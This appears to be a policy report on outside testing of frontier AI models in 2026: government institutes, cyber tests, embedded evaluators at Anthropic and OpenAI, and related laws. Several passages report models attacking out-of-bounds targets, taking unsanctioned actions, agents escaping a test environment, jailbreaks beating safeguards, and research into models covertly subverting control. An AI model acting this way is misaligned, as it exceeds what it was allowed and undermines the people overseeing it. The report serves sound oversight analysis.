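The 2026 index suggests that whether qualified outsiders are scarce depends on the kind of work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta together named twelve organisations, including two government institutes, that tested or advised on their flagship models. So companies could find outsiders to test models, although the pool was small. Apollo Research worked on three of the four models, and Irregular and SecureBio worked on two each. The claim of scarcity is more convincing for a full audit of a company's practices, which needs different skills and much deeper access. It is much less convincing as a reason for having no outside test at all, at least for companies that can afford to train frontier models.

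Companies may also hesitate to give access to inexperienced evaluators, who may struggle to gain experience without it, so each side can sincerely blame the other. METR staff suggested a way to settle who was responsible in particular cases. If METR had a formal arrangement with a company but was too busy to run an evaluation, they expected to say publicly that the company had done its part. A developer could similarly publish which evaluators it had asked, what access it had offered and why they declined.

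## What has government testing before release achieved?

Government testers have found weaknesses in frontier models, and developers have fixed some of them. The testers charge no fee and can use secret intelligence that private evaluators never see. However, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, depend on developers for access to models. Neither can block a release, and much of what they learn stays secret.

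### How the institutes get access to models

The UK government set up UK AISI, a research organisation inside a government department, in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. It gets access to models before release through agreements with companies. In its first year, it focused on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, which it identified partly by the computing power used to train them. It acknowledged that this approach could miss other dangerous models.

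The institute's early plan was to follow worrying results from automated tests with a standard tier of manual work and some attacks by experts, and then, if necessary, with the most intensive tests. The automated tier would take one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report, and the standard tier another one to two weeks, so all three in sequence could easily take over a month. The institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, enough under this plan for only the automated tests, though the institute's tools may have become faster since the plan was written.

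CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

### The joint tests of 2024

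The two institutes published their first joint test in November 2024. It covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before Anthropic released it that October. They tested the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. The American team tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals, and most of them worked. In December the institutes reported on OpenAI's o1, which they had tested in the same three areas before its release.

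The American and British institutes got conflicting results when they tested o1's cyber abilities. o1 solved 45% of the American institute's hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. On the British institute's apprentice-level challenges, it solved 36%, compared with 46% for the best earlier model. Either set of results alone would have been misleading about whether o1 was an advance. The institutes warned that their testing time and resources were limited.

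### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. This was a considerable change for xAI, which had reported no outside testing of Grok 4.1.

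By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards. The new agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other parts of the government can take part. Few private evaluators could offer developers similar facilities or expertise.

The announcement is much less specific about what developers must do in return. It says the agreements "enable" testing before release, but it sets no minimum period of access, no duty to publish and no required response to a bad result. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the aims. A developer could give CAISI a model for two days, ignore its advice and release the model on schedule without contradicting the announcement.

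### A classified test for hacking ability

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a separate voluntary scheme for cyber risks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also defends government networks, uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

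The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that allowed three days would still be taking part. Under the order, the scheme also does not authorize compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to join, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short to identify the risks. It also noted that federal systems holding sensitive details of several companies' models could attract attackers.

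The administration finished the details of its voluntary AI safety tests by 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had breached other companies' systems. The official who announced this did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). More than a month later, the White House still hadn't published the framework (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether a developer is following it.

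The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the work, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. They could probably catch technical errors but would protect less well against political pressure, because they work under contract to the Department of Defense.

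### An order to withdraw two models

Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department used a separate power, export controls, to bar Anthropic from supplying Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign national, as Fortune (2026) reported. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers.

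Anthropic said it believed there had been a misunderstanding and that it was working to restore access. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (quoted in LBC, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls.

A government whose testers can't block a release may still have the power to withdraw a model afterwards. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as applying to a model with advanced cyber capabilities but doesn't attribute it to a CAISI test, so the order is poor evidence that testing before release works. If officials had raised their objections during such a test, Anthropic could have dealt with them before customers came to rely on the models.

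### The Zero Energy tests

On 1 December 2026 the UK institute published its most alarming cyber results so far. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder practice networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Experts spent five months building it, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

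Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that all 12 attempts by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded, as did the 11 runs that GPT-6 Astra completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions, at the 95% confidence level.

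Although the test conditions favoured the models, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) is strong evidence of rapid progress, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right way to measure capability but means that the results don't apply to the public versions. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real security team would have had at least five hours to notice the intruder. A setup error also gave the models a head start, so the network may have been easier to break into than its designers intended.

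The tests reported in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) may not have taken place before release. OpenAI had started rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September, and GPT-6.2 Astra was available by November. The summary gives the date of publication but not the dates of the tests.

The AI Security Institute did run another test of GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model, when asked to complete a cyber evaluation, attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. Staff had again turned off the filters meant to block such attacks, so the result reflects the model's tendencies rather than how the finished product would behave.

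In that test, language models simulated everything GPT-6 Astra interacted with, so its attacks couldn't reach a real system. OpenAI reports that during an earlier evaluation with live internet access, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into a practice network. The institute hadn't told the model explicitly how it could use the internet, and identified this as a possible cause. Simulation prevents such accidents, but it may make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested.

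| Model | Government test | When the test took place | When the public saw results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Joint test of abilities and safeguards | Before release | About four weeks after release |
| OpenAI o1 | Joint test of abilities | Before release | About two weeks after release |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK simulation of unsanctioned attacks | Before public release | Late September, after release |
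| GPT-6 Astra | UK Zero Energy test | Date not given in summary | December, about three months after release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK Zero Energy test | Date not given in summary | December, after release |

In all five cases, customers could start using the model before they could read the test results. Developers have a fair reason to keep a product confidential only until they release it.

### Did a government finding change a safeguard or a release date?

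Developers have publicly confirmed at least three sets of repairs to safeguards after government testing. OpenAI and Anthropic both described this work in September 2025:

- CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a customer's behalf. Together they could have let an attacker take control of the agent's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. CAISI found these flaws in the released product.
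- The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Some of these led OpenAI to change its software or retrain its filters.
- Government testers found ways round Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests. Anthropic patched the weaknesses and, after one especially broad attack, restructured part of its safeguards.

These accounts come mainly from the developers, which had an interest in showing that the collaboration worked. Carvao (2026) reports in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that CAISI has also said its work with the two companies uncovered vulnerabilities that they later patched. The fixes were specific enough to be credible, and neither company had an obvious reason to invent flaws in its own products.

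There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a government finding delaying a release. Some delays may have happened in private, since a developer that postponed a launch by a week to fix a problem would have little reason to announce it. The government's contribution is also difficult to separate from everyone else's. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safety overview cites both internal and external testing, so government testers may have contributed to the improvement, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

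A test can be useful without delaying a release. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Companies can strengthen their networks whether or not OpenAI changes its model. They would have had more time to do so if the institute had tested the models and issued its warning before release.

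### Are governments better evaluators?

The best argument for government evaluators is that they have access to restricted information that private evaluators lack. To judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, a tester needs to know which steps are difficult and who might attempt them. UK AISI notes that this often requires highly sensitive information about particular attackers and methods. A private evaluator without that information might test the wrong step and wrongly conclude that the model was harmless.

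A government institute also doesn't need a developer's fees, so it avoids the main problem Gujarat's pollution auditors had. But it still needs access to models, and as long as testing is voluntary, an institute that embarrasses a developer may have to wait longer for the next one, as a nonprofit evaluator might.

CAISI depends on politicians for its budget. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more, so CAISI's entire budget would pay for ten at most.

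According to the same report, a new director of CAISI lost the job within days in April 2026, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The institute has had no permanent leader since then. It also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

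Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, had reported in October that three of the centre's senior officials would move there. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or play down findings to please the industry. Supporters say a centre closer to the president might get more attention and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result, but officials have seen a director dismissed within days, which gives them a reason to be careful about unwelcome results.

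The government also has an interest in the companies' success. In the executive order, it promises not to "stifle this innovation" and aims for global dominance in AI. That aim may make it reluctant to publicise a serious flaw in a leading American model, even if its testers are honest.

National-security priorities also limit what the testers look for. The executive order's scheme covers only cyber capabilities, and CAISI's agreements emphasise risks to national security. The UK institute's early programme was broader and also tested whether models could manipulate people's beliefs. If a developer announces that "the government tested our model", customers may think the test covered risks to them even if it covered only hacking.

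In the earlier worked example, a published pass raised the regulator's estimate of the probability that a model was safe from 0.7 to 0.917. If officials keep the result secret and the developer would release the model either way, the public's estimate should stay at 0.7. The officials learn a lot from the result, but under a voluntary scheme they can only try to persuade the developer to act on it.

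Carvao argues that Congress should settle these matters with a law that defines a narrow class of models to be tested, sets time limits, protects trade secrets and requires some public reporting. He warns that without such limits and protection from political interference, a safety review could gradually become licensing. The time limits would be contentious. IBM's chief executive, whom Carvao quotes, wants reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks", while the UK institute's most thorough tests could take several weeks on their own.

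A draft bill released in the House of Representatives in June 2026 would establish CAISI in law and give it $100 million a year, ten times its current budget. As Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*, the bill would not let any federal agency veto a release. The money would pay for more tests and the law would make the centre harder to dismantle, but a future administration could still withhold findings unless the law also required publication.

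A publication rule could require the institute to state, on the day of release, which version it tested, on what dates, for which kinds of risk, and whether the developer refused any request for access. This would reveal no classified methods. The institute could publish detailed findings once the developer had fixed the flaws.

Having two governments test the same model also provides some protection. In 2024 the British and American teams checked each other's assessments of o1. In the autumn of 2026, after CAISI had stopped publishing its research, the British institute still reported in detail on two American models, though only because OpenAI had chosen to give it access.

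## What have the inside-access pledges of 2026 delivered?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. By early December, METR had published its conclusions about Anthropic, though Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI had signed agreements with four assessors, on narrower terms than its chief executive had promised, and their work had barely begun. Both companies still decide for themselves whether to release a model.

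### Assessments before the pledges

Evaluators had worked inside both companies before September. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents and found several previously unknown problems. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

METR also reviewed what Anthropic wrote about its own models. In March, METR (2026) examined the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and thought that the company had generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of Anthropic's February report on automated AI research, saying that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, but METR thought the results provided little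 evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. Anthropic kept working with METR after this review, so METR did not lose its access for criticizing the company harshly.

For the Frontier Risk Report, also from May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also supplied private information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report that could include a company's non-public information only with that company's approval. A company could therefore withhold such information without having to justify it.

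OpenAI's first embedded assessment followed the Hugging Face incident. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't send prompts to the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

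In each case, the company chose to give outsiders access on that occasion. A lasting pledge would let evaluators plan their work, and would give the public a commitment to hold the company to if the invitations stopped.

### The promises of September

Dario Amodei's September essay called on every frontier company to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how the company trained its models as well as the finished models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was committing to this immediately, whatever others did, in the passage quoted by Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

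Sam Altman followed on 12 September with a promise to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, according to Charnock and colleagues, which commits them to much less than a promise would. In the earlier model of commitments, a developer that promises alone has to wait while its rivals carry on. Amodei took that risk, and his main rival made a matching pledge within days, but that pledge reduces Anthropic's disadvantage only if OpenAI keeps it.

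Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time to fix problems before findings are published. This is normal practice for a security flaw that attackers could use. It is harder to defend for a finding about the company's conduct, and without a time limit it could delay a report until after the release it was about.

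On 29 September, companies including Anthropic and OpenAI joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, and the date for hiring external auditors is 31 December. The accord is only "morally binding", so a company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. It also commits companies to less than Amodei and Altman had promised, because a company could comply by hiring an outside auditor to examine its documents, without giving anyone employee-level access to its systems.

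### What METR got from Anthropic

Anthropic was the first to act on its pledge. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information but can't veto the publication of METR's conclusions.

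Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and give the public their reasoned conclusions. The company also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. With more evaluators, someone would be more likely to catch a problem that METR missed.

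The first large result came on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

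METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Testing a finished model could not have produced these estimates, because they depend on how the whole company works. METR had started this work a month before Amodei's pledge, so the result can't be credited entirely to the pledge.

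### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because the report is about what makes AI research faster, and publishing the details might speed up the race that worries METR.

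METR could state its main conclusions freely. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator could have reached a different conclusion from the same material, and outsiders would have been unable to tell which was right.

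METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows more clearly what the public gained. It compared Anthropic's public claims from August with the private version. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

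In the public version of its report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than twofold. The private version was less definite, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

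Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, but it omitted doubts that mattered because the estimate was so close to the threshold. An evaluator who had seen only the public version could not have discovered the omission. This case is the best evidence so far that evaluators with inside access can correct a company's account of itself, even when the company controls what they may quote.

Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it wasn't independent, it had too few staff, and Anthropic could take away any authority it had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where living with or dating someone at the audited company would normally count as a conflict of interest.

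METR's November reports are evidence against the most pessimistic version of this argument, since METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about an important threshold. They don't resolve the concern about authority. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but those supervisors have legal powers, and the bank can't remove them. Anthropic could end METR's access after any report it disliked, though doing so would bring some bad publicity.

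### What OpenAI agreed with its assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main terms. All four assessments concern alignment and safeguards while OpenAI is training models or using them internally, and each assessor examines a different subject.

Apollo Research will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers. It will assess four claims:

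- Training did not reward models for subverting control.
- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will publish two reports and include a list of questions they couldn't assess.

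METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including behaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it and can sample transcripts, monitoring records and intermediate versions of the model. The two have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

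Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests to see how well they capture behaviour such as deception. Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, for six weeks from early December. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, which are its structured arguments that a model is safe enough. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

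Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and he has a point. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps fix a training run isn't well placed to tell the public how well it went.

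The table compares Anthropic's arrangement with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are most detailed.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Number not announced; OpenAI approves each person |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Scope | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up research | Whether models could covertly subvert control | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
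| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Redaction | Any non-public information, in the November reports | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on unreleased models |
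| Publication delay | Main report appeared a week after the work ended | OpenAI's principles include time to fix findings first | Same principle; OpenAI sees the report in advance |
| Use of staff interviews | About 15 interviews for the main report | Publishable only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently | None listed in the terms |
| Power over release | None | None | None |

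These terms are a clear improvement on OpenAI's earlier ones. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said it reviewed and approved assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Its sample contract also treated the agreement's terms as confidential, which could prevent an evaluator from telling readers what it had agreed to. A year later, Apollo Research can explain its conditions and limits in public, and Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

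The scale has grown too. If all six of Apollo's staff work full time, their pilot will take about 100 person-weeks, compared with about 28 for METR's assessment at Anthropic and three for the first pilot in March.

### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce says the access under its agreement is "not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's promise, and Transluce has no obvious reason to understate what it received.

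Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, was more critical. She told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to have permission to talk to employees. She considers interviews important because employees "tell you what you're missing". None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

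Apollo Research may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee worried about a safety problem might reasonably say nothing, since the company would learn who had spoken. This is a significant weakness, because such an employee may know about a problem that no document records.

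A second rule lets Apollo publish information from its conversations only if it has a formal statement from OpenAI confirming the information (an attestation) or independent proof. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that there was something to disclose, but not whether OpenAI was withholding a trade secret, an embarrassing fact or an employee's mistaken belief.

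OpenAI says that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get statements about things they learn informally.

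Companies have good reasons to be cautious. Charnock and colleagues note that on-site evaluators will come across more sensitive information than remote ones, sometimes by accident, and that the work takes up employees' time. They suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them and limiting what they can take away. A rule for confirming casual remarks with the company could also keep errors out of a public report. These concerns don't fully explain the narrow scopes, because Anthropic faces the same risks from on-site evaluators and still gave METR access close to that of its own risk team.

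Mowshowitz thinks the November agreements plausibly satisfy the White House accord, which OpenAI cited, but not Altman's pledge, which it didn't mention. That seems right. Altman set no deadline, so OpenAI could still keep his promise by widening the access in 2027. Until then the pledge is unfulfilled, even if the agreements are called a first phase, because they don't give evaluators the access Altman said they would get.

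### The agreements judged by GovAI's questions

Charnock and colleagues pose seven design questions that set a more demanding standard than either company's announcement. Their paper, a GovAI project with several outside researchers, lists options for each question and recommends some of them.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; limits on what agents can do; alignment of models | At least all three |
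| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | All three, with access equal to that of comparable employees |
| How long does the assessment last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| When does it take place? | At the developer's discretion, periodically, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
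| What terms govern it? | Access rights, security, independence and legal protection | Terms agreed in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, under the evaluator's editorial control |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board; later a government body |

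Anthropic comes closest on duration and information. Its arrangement is ongoing, and its evaluators have roughly the same access as employees who do similar work, which nearly matches the paper's wording. OpenAI's pilots are short by comparison. The paper accepts periodic assessments of flexible length as a temporary measure where continuous ones aren't yet feasible, so Transluce's six weeks could be a reasonable start if the fuller assessment takes place.

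OpenAI's agreements cover alignment thoroughly and monitoring partly. They include less about the limits on what internal agents can do, an odd gap after agents got out of a test environment. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 has covered monitoring, misalignment and research speed, though in separate projects over several months.

Transluce has the best arrangement for raising concerns. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go to the committee directly. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings, so at least one body with some power over OpenAI will know what the public version leaves out. Transluce's terms don't involve a government.

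Charnock and colleagues also want developers to publish a response to each report, saying which recommendations they will adopt and how. Transluce's published terms do not require this of OpenAI. Without such a requirement, a developer can accept a critical report and do nothing, and outsiders might take a year to notice.

All seven questions assume that evaluators know what a good result would look like. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. AI companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that someone could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A model may also do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to do well on that kind of test.

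Apollo's agreement partly answers this, because it names four claims that evidence could count against. A regulator could compare the final report with each claim. Deciding how much evidence is enough to accept a claim still takes judgement, and for now Apollo will make that decision.

### Inside access and testing before release

Access during development can reveal dangers that arise before a finished model exists. Apollo Research gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to corrupt the training of its successor. Evaluators who already know a company's systems can also investigate faster after an incident, because nobody has to negotiate access first.

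But the public can't learn from any of this whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. That depends on the model's abilities and the safeguards around the released product. OpenAI's four pilots don't address this question. METR has continued to do both kinds of work. On 22 September, while its staff were assessing research speed at Anthropic, it published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

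The new agreements also aren't tied to release dates. Transluce's pilot should end around mid-January, and its terms don't prevent OpenAI from releasing a model before then. Transluce can't publish results about unreleased models. If it found something alarming in one in December, it could tell OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee, but it couldn't tell the public until the model was released. For customers and regulators who depend on public reports, that is no better than the government tests whose results appeared weeks after release.

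A developer could connect the two kinds of scrutiny with little effort by letting its embedded evaluators publish a short statement on release day, like the one suggested earlier for government institutes. The evaluators could also say whether they had raised any serious concern that the developer hadn't resolved.

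## What does the law require?

No US law requires developers to have outsiders test a frontier model before releasing it. European rules come closer, because a developer that signs the EU's code of practice agrees to outside evaluation, with two exceptions. In China, many public AI services must complete a government filing before launch, but the filing deals mainly with the content of their answers.

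Laws on outside scrutiny can impose four kinds of duty:

- Disclosure: the developer must say whether outsiders assessed the model.
- Outside evaluation: outsiders must test the model.
- Compliance audit: outsiders must check whether the company followed the law and its own safety framework.
- Approval: the developer must get an authority's permission before release.

A company can satisfy a disclosure duty by reporting that it used no outside testers. It can also pass a compliance audit even if no outsider has ever tested its models.

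| Law or code | Duty | Who must comply | Maximum penalty | Status on 5 December 2026 | Outside test before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer evaluates the model; the Commission can order its own evaluation | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Only if the Commission orders one |
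| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation | Developers that sign | None of its own; fines under the Act | In use, voluntary | Yes, with two exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure | Large frontier developers | $1 million | In force since 1 January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure and yearly compliance audit | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | No |
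| China's generative AI rules | Assessment and filing, close to approval | Public services that can influence opinion | Suspension of the service | In force since August 2023 | Yes in practice, by officials |

### Disclosure in California and New York

The three American laws share the same thresholds. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including their affiliates' revenue. The laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escapes control.

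Under California's SB 53, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Its safety framework must also describe how it uses outside evaluators. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the company writes this description itself and that neither California nor New York requires an audit. New York's law imposes nearly the same duties, but it gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents, while California gives them 15 days.

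Disclosure still has some value. These laws require a large developer to say something about outside testing of a new frontier model, so customers can compare what developers report. But a developer could truthfully report "limited involvement by one outside organisation" without saying how long the evaluator had, what it asked for or what it found.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the law is officially called, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

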